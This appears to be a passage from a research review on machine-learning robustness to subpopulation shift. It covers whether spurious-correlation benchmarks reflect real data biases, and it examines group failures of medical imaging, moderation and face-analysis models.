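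ImageNetBG fails all three tests. It has no attribute labels, so its groups are just its classes, and ERM does about equally well on all of them. MultiNLI passes the first two tests but fails the third. Bell and colleagues built a control dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe with no usable shortcut, and it gets the same results as MultiNLI. The tests have no fixed pass marks. MetaShift passes with a spread of 3.0 points across methods, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2.

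The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain than the one about ImageNetBG. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that values from BERT, which they use for text, can't be compared with those from ResNet-50, which they use for images. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the study, so any trend across benchmarks that includes MultiNLI must also include image datasets.

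The CheXpert results point to a weakness in K. Race and gender barely predict the diagnosis in this dataset, yet its K is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds. Class imbalance probably explains this. Weighting examples by group size also balances the classes, and class balancing alone produces most of the WGA gain on CheXpert. K therefore seems to measure how much reweighting helps the worst group, whether or not a spurious correlation caused that group's low accuracy.

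### Does the closest benchmark pick the best method?

Bell and colleagues advise a developer with a new dataset to compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that performs best there. They tested this advice by treating each dataset in turn as new. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with using balanced sampling, which had the best average over the valid ones. One of the test datasets, Dollar Street, contains photographs of household objects grouped by world region. The table gives the WGA of the chosen method.

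| Dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Colored digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |

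Choosing a method by its results on the closest benchmark worked better than choosing by the average over all benchmarks on six of the eight datasets. Bell and colleagues count five because they include only datasets where this strategy was the best of the three or tied for best. Four of the six gains were under two points, and three of those were under one. On MetaShift the strategy lost 3.6 points, so its average gain over the eight datasets was about 0.3 points. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks gained about 0.8 points. Neither average gain is large enough to establish which strategy is better.

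MetaShift also shows a practical limit, because no benchmark closely resembled it. The nearest was the set of colored digits, 0.62 away in K, and NICO++ was almost as close at 0.65, so a small change in K would have changed the recommendation.

Even benchmarks that match almost perfectly can have different winners. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same group sizes and the same K, but reweighting won on Citybirds, while LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of images, won on Waterbirds. Reweighting was only 0.3 points behind on Waterbirds, so both methods did well on both benchmarks and only first place changed. In Yang and colleagues' results, with nearly the same procedure, DFR won on Waterbirds.

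The advice also doesn't help a developer without group labels, because computing K requires them both to find the worst group and to train the reweighted network. A developer with labels can compare a few methods directly on the new dataset. Group DRO, reweighting, balanced sampling and CRT are sensible candidates, because Bell and colleagues found that all four had high WGA on most benchmarks and varied relatively little from one benchmark to another.

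### What has changed since

SubpopBench remains a common starting point. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still cites it as the field's common framework. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reruns SubpopBench's baselines but reports them separately from results with a stronger ERM network. Separating them is sensible because pretraining can matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on Waterbirds. After pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images, it reached a WGA of 51.2% with ERM and 80.4% with DFR. After pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images, the figures were 82.7% and 87.5%, so DFR's lead fell from 29 points to 5.

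Waterbirds is losing favor as a benchmark. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) drops it because it has labeling errors and only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and because existing methods already score about as high as they can. Scores on Waterbirds also depend on which species are in each group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the minority group between training and testing, the WGA of most existing methods dropped notably.

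Rankings can even reverse on the same dataset with the same features. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compares methods that remove bias from the embeddings of a pretrained model such as CLIP. On Waterbirds, PRISM beat FairerCLIP by 64.8% to 60.9% when a linear classifier made the predictions, but FairerCLIP won by 77.4% to 67.9% when the prediction was the class with the most similar embedding. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes, every method that relied on a language model to name the spurious attributes did worse than a linear classifier with no debiasing.

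Newer benchmarks try to make comparisons more consistent or to cover neglected cases. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) found that differences in code and metrics made published results hard to compare, so they put 12 methods and seven image datasets into one framework, *VB-Mitigator*. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares 30 existing methods with a new one on data in tables, such as census and bank records. The new method needs no group labels for training or model selection.

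The tests that Bell and colleagues proposed have parallels in other areas. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* examines benchmarks for data from new sources, where ERM often achieves the highest accuracy. It concludes that many of these datasets do not contain the harmful changes in spurious correlations that they are supposed to test, which amounts to failing the first of those tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether 56 AI benchmarks agree with others that carry the same label. Capability benchmarks mostly ranked models alike, but correlations among benchmarks of bias, refusal and safety detection were often close to zero or negative.

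## Do benchmarks resemble the biases in real data?

Most benchmarks put a strong misleading cue in every example, but such cues are rare in some real datasets. Several methods that beat ordinary training (ERM) on these benchmarks do worse than ERM when the cue is rare or absent.

### How researchers build a biased dataset

To build a benchmark, a researcher usually picks a spurious attribute, pairs each of its values with one class, and fills the training set so that the pairing holds for over 95% of examples. Waterbirds pairs water backgrounds with waterbirds and land backgrounds with landbirds. In one version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, each of the ten digits has its own color. In a table with one row per class and one column per attribute value, nearly all the examples lie on the diagonal.

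Every example in such a dataset is therefore either bias-aligned (its attribute fits the usual pairing) or bias-conflicting (its attribute does not). None is bias-neutral, or free of any misleading cue. An ordinary collection of bird photographs would also include birds against a plain sky, where the background gives little information about the class.

### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe a dataset's bias with two numbers. The first is bias magnitude, which measures how much one attribute value a changes the class proportions. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the proportions in the whole dataset and those among examples with that value:

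$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid a)}$$

The magnitude is zero if the value gives no information about the class. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and 95% of the examples with value a belong to one of them. Then

$$\rho_a = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

(a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). With a 60/40 split, the magnitude is only about 0.02.

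The second number is bias prevalence, the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

$$Prv = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(a)$$

Kuang and colleagues set θ to 0.1, which corresponds to a split of about 71/29 for two balanced classes. The benchmarks they examined had a prevalence of 1. Prevalence was 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of everyday internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 for race in COMPAS, the data on defendants' predicted risk of reoffending.

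Low prevalence is expected when a cue is rare. Suppose two classes are equally common, a cue appears in 10% of images, and 95% of those images belong to class A. The cue raises the share of class A by 45 points, from 50% to 95%. In the remaining 90% of images, the share falls by only 5 points, to 45%, since the overall share must stay at 50%. The magnitudes are 0.83 with the cue and 0.005 without it, so the prevalence is 0.10.

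Kuang and colleagues use a general version of this argument to conclude that high prevalence requires the attribute to be as common as the class it goes with, and both to be close to 50%. But under their proof, the two frequencies must match exactly only as the bias approaches its maximum. If the classes are balanced and a value counts as biased at half the maximum shift, the attribute can appear in anywhere from a third to two thirds of the examples.

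### Methods that rely on a biased helper

Many methods that work without group labels first train a deliberately biased helper model. Learning from Failure (LfF), for instance, gives more weight to examples that are hard for the helper. Kuang and colleagues tested LfF on four versions each of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in which the type of corruption serves as the cue. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test images. DiD is their proposed fix.

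| Bias in the training data | MNIST: ERM | MNIST: LfF | MNIST: LfF with DiD | CIFAR10: ERM | CIFAR10: LfF | CIFAR10: LfF with DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| All ten cue values, each 50% one class | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| One cue value, 98% one class | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| All ten cue values, each 98% one class | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.6% |

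LfF beats ERM only in the last row, which is structured like the usual benchmarks. On unbiased digits, LfF loses 24 points. Using LfF is therefore a considerable risk for a developer who doesn't know whether a dataset is biased.

Kuang and colleagues explain the losses by what the helper learns. When nearly every example is bias-aligned, the helper can fit most of the data with the cue alone, but when most examples are neutral, it has to learn the digits themselves. Its loss on the neutral examples is then low, so LfF gives them little weight, even though they provide the best information about the core feature. The recorded weights followed this pattern in the version with one biased color.

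The repair, Debias in Destruction (DiD), destroys the core feature in the examples used to train the helper. For most images, it cuts the picture into patches and shuffles them, which removes an object's shape but leaves its color. For text, it shuffles the words, which keeps any negation words but destroys the sentence's meaning. For CelebA, where the core feature is hair color, it converts the photographs to grayscale. The final classifier still trains on intact examples.

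To use DiD, the developer does not need to know the misleading cue, but does need a way to destroy the core feature without destroying the cue. This is easier for digits, which differ only in shape, than for the objects in CIFAR10, which also differ in texture and color. Kuang and colleagues think this is why the gains on CIFAR10 are smaller.

DiD mostly undoes the harm done by LfF. LfF with DiD is slightly to moderately worse than ERM on average in each of the first three rows of the table. But it helps on the digits with one biased color, where its accuracy on bias-conflicting examples was 90.5%, compared with 85.2% for ERM.

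Kuang and colleagues also added DiD to Just Train Twice (JTT), which retrains on a first network's errors. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose from 73.1% to 81.6% on CelebA, from 59.5% to 65.9% on CivilComments, and from 73.0% to 75.7% on MultiNLI, where it was still below ERM's 76.4%. The largest gain was on Waterbirds, from 65.3% to 82.7%, so DiD can also help on a standard benchmark.

### Is real bias always rare?

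The evidence that real biases have low prevalence comes from very few datasets. Kuang and colleagues show that, like COCO and COMPAS, census data on race and income and German credit data on age and creditworthiness lack the diagonal pattern. But they acknowledge in an appendix that CelebA has it when the task is to detect heavy makeup and the attribute is gender, a correlation that occurs naturally in the photographs.

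The hair-color task in CelebA falls between the two patterns. The table shows bias magnitudes for CelebA and Waterbirds, calculated from their training counts using the formula.

| Dataset | Attribute value | Share of examples | Class proportion, overall → given this value | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water background | 26% | 23% → 85% waterbirds | 0.96 |
| Waterbirds | Land background | 74% | 23% → 1.6% waterbirds | 0.43 |
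| CelebA | Man | 42% | 15% → 2% blond | 0.18 |
| CelebA | Woman | 58% | 15% → 24% blond | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is 1 for Waterbirds and 0.42 for CelebA. At 0.02, it would be 1 for both. A dataset's prevalence thus depends on the task, the attribute and the threshold.

Prevalence is also measured for only one attribute at a time, and a photograph contains many. If 20 independent cues each had a prevalence of 0.08, about 81% of images would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.92^20). So a low prevalence for skateboards does not mean that most photographs in COCO are free of misleading cues.

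Like mutual information, magnitude does not show whether a network can use the cue. A low-magnitude cue may still matter if the core feature is hard to recognize.

In the tests of LfF, the conditions with little or no bias are artificial, and one does not match its description. Kuang and colleagues describe the version in which each color has its usual digit half the time as low in both magnitude and prevalence. But with ten classes, each color has a magnitude of about 0.37, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1. They class none of the examples in this version as neutral, so neglecting neutral examples cannot explain why LfF does badly on it. The versions with one biased color or no bias test that explanation better.

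Kuang and colleagues also used the default settings from the original papers. Tuning them might have reduced the losses, although this is hard without group labels. They did not test balancing or last-layer retraining on datasets with rare cues, so their results do not show that those methods would fail too.

A study of clinical data also suggests that severe bias makes robust methods look more useful. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested methods designed for data from new sources after adding artificial correlations. These methods beat ERM by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme and then reversed in the test data, where ERM did worse than chance. Even then, they fell well short of an ERM model trained without the added cue.

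### When the minority group itself changes

Standard benchmarks change the group proportions between training and testing but usually keep each group much the same. In practice, a small training group may cover only part of the variety within that group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests this by changing the smallest or most neglected group. In its version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, and all of those in the test set do. In its two-class version of Colored MNIST, the images of one group are upright in training and rotated 90 degrees in the test set. The table gives WGA.

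| Method | Digits, original | Digits, rotated group | CelebA, original | CelebA, group with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| Hierarchical method | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

(A random 25% of the digit labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognized every digit would score about 75%.)

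Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA even though it had the correct group label for every training image. Its guarantee assumes that the cases within each group do not change.

The hierarchical method adds protection within groups. Let z(x) be the network's internal features for an image x. The method trains on the worst nearby features z′ instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,E_g\left[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\| \le \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}} \ell(z', y)\right]$$

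The allowed distance shrinks as the group size n_g grows. On Waterbirds it is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment for group DRO scales the same way, but it adds a fixed amount to a group's loss instead of changing the examples.

Group DRO's WGA on Waterbirds fell by about two points, from 94.1% to 91.7%, when the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test set. The 94.1% was measured without this shift, after mislabeled landbirds in the original dataset were corrected. With those errors left in, WGA was only 90.6%, which made the shift first appear to improve accuracy.

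*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, from September 2026, repeats the tests on digits and CelebA and adds one on text. In the text training data, toxic comments that mention Black people never also mention white people, while in the test set they always do. On this test, Group DRO had a WGA of 34.8% and the hierarchical method had 40.8%. ERM reached 36.8%, and four of five existing methods that need few or no group labels did worse than that.

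The new method in that paper uses validation data to learn how much protection each group needs. It reached 82.8% on CelebA, compared with 72.4% for the hierarchical method, and up to 59.5% on the comments. But a version without any protection within groups reached 77.0% and 57.9%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the group-labeled validation set to train the network's features. The methods it was compared with used that set only for tuning, if at all.

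These tests show that a classifier with a good WGA on one sample of a group may do worse on another. They probably exaggerate the problem, because each replaces all cases of one type with cases of another. If group DRO were right on 89% of blond men without glasses and 60% of those with them, and 20% wore glasses, its accuracy on the whole group would be about 83%. Few of the blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the score for those who do is also uncertain.

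### Natural shifts in WILDS

Another approach is to look for shifts that already exist. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets, assembled with the help of experts in each field. Some test a model on new sources, such as photographs from wildlife cameras not used in training or tissue slides from a new hospital. CivilComments tests subpopulation shift, with groups defined by toxicity and the identities that a comment mentions. Other datasets combine new sources with subpopulation shift. In one, a model learns to identify land use in satellite images from earlier years and is tested on each region in later years. In one test it was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

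Koh and colleagues argue that success on artificial shifts may not transfer to natural ones. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. They also consider artificial datasets useful because researchers can change one factor at a time. In real data, several factors can change at once, so a drop in accuracy on satellite images from Africa could come from different buildings, fewer training images or a misleading cue.

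The natural shifts in WILDS are not a representative sample, however, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance. They examined others where it did not, including data on police stops, street scenes for self-driving cars and online reviews, and left them out. WILDS therefore shows that natural shifts can seriously reduce performance, but not how often they do.

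A natural shift also doesn't necessarily test reliance on a spurious attribute. Lynch and colleagues point out that the satellite dataset tests models on images from later years without reversing the correlations in the training data. A model could keep using a shortcut and still do well on this dataset.

### When a shortcut still helps

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* turns this objection into a test. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like the training set are also more accurate on data from new sources, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Some researchers take it as evidence that spurious correlations rarely cause harm. The paper argues that such benchmarks cannot reveal reliance on a spurious cue, because the cue is still useful in their test data.

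The earlier example shows why. One model follows a core cue that is right in 85% of cases everywhere, while another follows a spurious cue that is right in 95% of the training cases.

| How often the spurious cue is right in the new data | Model using the core cue | Model using the spurious cue | Better model in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 90% | The one using the spurious cue |
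| 85% | 85% | 85% | Neither |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | The one using the core cue |

In the first case, the model with the higher training accuracy is also more accurate on the new data. The spurious cue has become less reliable, but not enough to put a model that uses it at a disadvantage. The ranking reverses only when the cue's reliability drops below 85%. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

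The researchers then checked datasets from WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used collection, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. In 2025, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, published an account of the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, which recommends preferring benchmarks without this pattern. It also recommends against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide the few that do test for shortcuts.

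Such a benchmark can still fairly test a model for a particular use. If a hospital's new patients resemble those in the first row of the table, the model with the shortcut will make fewer errors overall. The benchmark is unsuitable only for measuring how a model would perform if the cue stopped working.

Accuracy on the line can also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which generally better models do worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes one case, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs).

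A search for examples with this pattern will find some by chance, so the result is more informative if the examples have something in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their subsets are semantically coherent, though this alone does not show that a spurious cue caused the errors.

### What a realistic benchmark would need

A realistic benchmark should include examples without the misleading cue and specify how strong and common the cue is. It should also have a version with no bias, because methods such as LfF can seriously hurt performance on unbiased data. Including several cues of different strengths would make it more realistic.

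The cue must be unreliable enough in the test data that a model using it performs worse. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these correlations. The test set should also cover the variety within each group, including types of cases that are rare in training. To show how common harmful shifts are, researchers would also have to publish the datasets where they found no harm.

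Testing at realistic proportions takes many images. If a cue appears in 8% of images and misleads in 5% of those, only 0.4% of all images are bias-conflicting. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points takes 250 bias-conflicting images, and finding that many would require about 62,500 randomly chosen images. A benchmark can reduce this number by keeping natural proportions in training and deliberately collecting more of the rare cases for testing. The validation set should also keep the natural proportions.

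## What is known about group failures in high-stakes use?

Medicine provides the most evidence on group failures outside benchmarks. Much of it concerns chest X-rays, because several large public collections record patients' age and sex, and two also record race. Studies of these collections repeatedly find that models make different errors for different groups of patients. Researchers disagree about the cause, which determines whether retraining the model would help.

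### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public X-ray collections and on all three combined (707,626 images). One of the labels the networks predicted was "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the false positive rate for this label, or the share of sick patients whom the network labels as healthy. These patients would wait longer if a hospital used the network to decide whom to see first.

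On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though there were very few test images of the oldest patients.

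Groups with more underdiagnosis usually had less overdiagnosis, meaning that the network called fewer of their healthy patients sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would have raised both rates, so the network must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. But the same pattern would appear if the network's "no finding" scores were higher overall for some groups, since with a shared threshold it would then call more of their patients healthy, whether or not they were sick.

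### Prevalence and label quality

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that the experiment could not separate bias in the model from bias in the data, partly because disease is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, "no finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40.

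Suppose an X-ray has features that are five times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. If the model can infer the patient's group from the image, the probability of "no finding" should be

$$\frac{5 \times 0.07}{5 \times 0.07 + 0.93} \approx 27\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{5 \times 0.21}{5 \times 0.21 + 0.79} \approx 57\%$$

With a threshold of 50%, the model would classify only the second patient as healthy, although both patients have the same evidence of disease. It would therefore miss sick patients more often in the healthier group, even if every probability were correct.

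The other reason is that labels may be wrong more often for some groups. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 sick patients, and that doctors mislabeled 20 of those in group B as healthy. A model that recognizes all 200 would be marked wrong on those 20, while a model that copies the doctors' mistakes would miss them and get a perfect score. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that a random split gives the test set the same kind of labeling errors as the training set, so the test cannot expose this failure.

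The labels are also noisy in general. Software extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when researchers compared the CheXpert labels with radiologists' own annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1.)

The two problems need different remedies. If the groups differ only in their makeup or in how common disease is, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds. If doctors systematically overlooked disease in one group, someone has to relabel the images. Bernhardt and colleagues do not suggest the models are fair, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that the labels might reflect bias in past care.

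### Is the problem in the ranking or the threshold?

In 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether medical imaging models rank patients less well in some groups or only make different errors at a shared threshold. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinas. Each of their 133 models was a linear classifier on the features of one of 13 public pretrained networks. They set each model's threshold so that the model detected 80% of positive validation cases, and applied it to all patients.

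Of these models, 117 detected findings in chest X-rays, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The table shows the results by race for the two hospitals that recorded patients' race. Each difference is between the groups with the highest and lowest values.

| | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC difference expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
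| Models with a significant AUROC difference | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Median false positive difference expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant false positive difference | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

For every 100 images without the finding, the typical Boston model raised about 12 more false alarms in the group with the highest false positive rate than in the group with the lowest. Sampling error probably inflates this gap somewhat.

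Testing each hospital separately was important because a difference between the hospitals could look like a difference between races. Most of the Black patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined patients from both hospitals, the AUROC difference by race became significant in 40 of the 117 models.

Patient age and camera angle did not explain the false positive results either. When the comparison held hospital, age band and angle fixed, the difference was still significant in 88 models. But the comparison did not hold disease prevalence or label quality fixed, so the objections of Bernhardt and colleagues still apply.

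### Why check the threshold before retraining?

If a classifier's error rates differ between two groups but it ranks cases in both with no clear difference in accuracy, this suggests that one group's scores are higher overall. A developer can address this by changing the decision threshold, without retraining.

The Boston results fit this explanation. If a model gives one group lower scores overall, that group should have fewer false alarms and more missed findings. In 60 of the 117 models, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic or Latino patients' images without the finding and 28% of White patients' images without it. But it detected the finding in 50% of Hispanic or Latino patients' images that showed it, compared with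 70% for White patients. The evidence from Stanford is weaker, as the same group had the lowest rate on both measures in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance.

A lower threshold for the Hispanic or Latino group would therefore find more disease but also cause more false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does, and missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than taking an unnecessary second look.

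Changing the pretraining had little effect. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 more networks, some on equal numbers of images from each race category and some on radiology reports with demographic terms removed. The median false positive difference within hospitals was 9.6 points with race-balanced pretraining, 8.9 points with the natural data, and 9.3 points even with random, untrained features. But the last layer of every network was trained on the same unbalanced images, so these results do not show what balancing that layer's data would do.

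Larger medical models can have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that one such model's underdiagnosis rate on MIMIC differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more underdiagnosis again had less overdiagnosis.

Age is also the main exception to the threshold explanation. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, AUROC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 of 117 chest X-ray models. A developer who finds such a gap needs a better model or better data for that group. AUROC differences between insurance types were also common, but none remained significant within age bands.

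### No significant difference is not the same as equality

The race groups may still differ in AUROC. In Boston, a typical model's difference had to exceed about 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for testing many models. A model with an AUROC of 0.85 in one group and 0.78 in another would usually have shown no significant difference.

Lotfinia and colleagues also measured how often their test detects a real problem. They shuffled race among the patients, then added noise to the smallest group's scores to make its ranking worse. The test detected the problem 25% of the time when the noise produced a typical AUROC difference of 0.042, and 64% of the time when the difference was 0.078. The 117 models share the same patients, so their results are not independent.

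Showing that a classifier performs similarly enough on two groups requires another kind of test. The developer first chooses the largest acceptable difference, such as 0.02, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend such a test on larger groups of patients. Larger groups matter even more for skin and retinal images, where they found no significant AUROC differences but had far fewer images.

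### The case against separate thresholds

Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any method of adjusting thresholds, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already raised several objections to using a different one for each group:

- Small groups have too few patients for a reliable threshold.
- The number of thresholds multiplies with each attribute. Two sexes, four race groups, four age bands and three types of insurance would require 96.
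- Race is partly a social category, and the same person may report it differently at different times.
- One threshold per group may not be able to equalize both kinds of error. Equalizing them could then require deliberately making the model worse for some patients.

Thresholds can also be set separately for each camera angle instead of for each patient group. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter that reduced a difference in underdiagnosis between race groups this way. The method doesn't require knowing a patient's race, but it helps only if the camera angle accounts for part of the gap.

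Thresholds would also need checking at each hospital. In Boston, Hispanic or Latino patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 of the 117 models. At Stanford, where the comparison did not include that group, Black patients had the lowest rate in 68. An adjustment that narrows the gap at one hospital could leave it unchanged or widen it at another.

### A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another

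Methods that use group labels face the same difficulty. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, combining four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods, including ERM, group DRO and resampling. Another, DANN, trains a network so that a second network cannot predict the patient's group from its features.

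Group-robust training worked well on patients from the same hospital as the training data. In detecting an enlarged heart, the share of cases that the best ERM models missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. But fairer models for "no finding" tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups and lower precision on average.

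Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was positive but weak. In one of the best cases, detecting fluid around the lungs across age groups, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was 0.98.

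Moving a model to a new hospital can create a performance gap by affecting one group more than another. One ERM model trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women there. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, producing a gap of 3.2 points that an audit at Stanford could not have revealed.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a model without data from the new hospital. They excluded models with a poor overall AUROC. Choosing the remaining model whose features contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN also did best among the training methods.

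The advantage is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. One is about 10⁻⁹⁴, but the test used can't give a value that small from only 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The p-values therefore seem to come from comparing 1,000 bootstrap samples of those results, which would make them far too small.

Removing demographic information can also remove useful predictors. Yang and colleagues note that sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so a model for that disease should take it into account. They recommend monitoring each group's results at every hospital that uses a model, because no test at the hospital where it was developed can guarantee that it will be fair elsewhere.

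### Toxic comments and dialect

Moderation tools have some of the same problems. On CivilComments, even the best robust method in the earlier comparison misclassified about a quarter of the comments in its worst group.

Better training may not be enough to fix a group failure when the labels are biased. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was in the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. Giving the group more weight in training would not correct such labels, and could teach the classifier to reproduce them more faithfully.

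### Face analysis

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made unequal accuracy in commercial face analysis widely known. They tested three products that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These products are now old, but the August 2026 audit of face classifiers described earlier still found large gaps.

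Face recognition checks whether two photographs show the same person. A false match can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or make an innocent person a suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Many algorithms had high rates for East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not, which suggests that training data may matter. As in the chest X-ray studies, a single threshold can produce error rates that vary widely between groups.

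### What developers disclose

Buyers of medical AI often cannot check how it performs for different groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 published studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Of the studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age or race, but only 77 also reported the product's performance for any such group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to report group performance.

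An overall result puts only a weak limit on what could be happening in a group. If a product detects a share S of all cases and a group makes up a share x of those cases, its sensitivity for the group could be as low as

$$S_{min} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{x}$$

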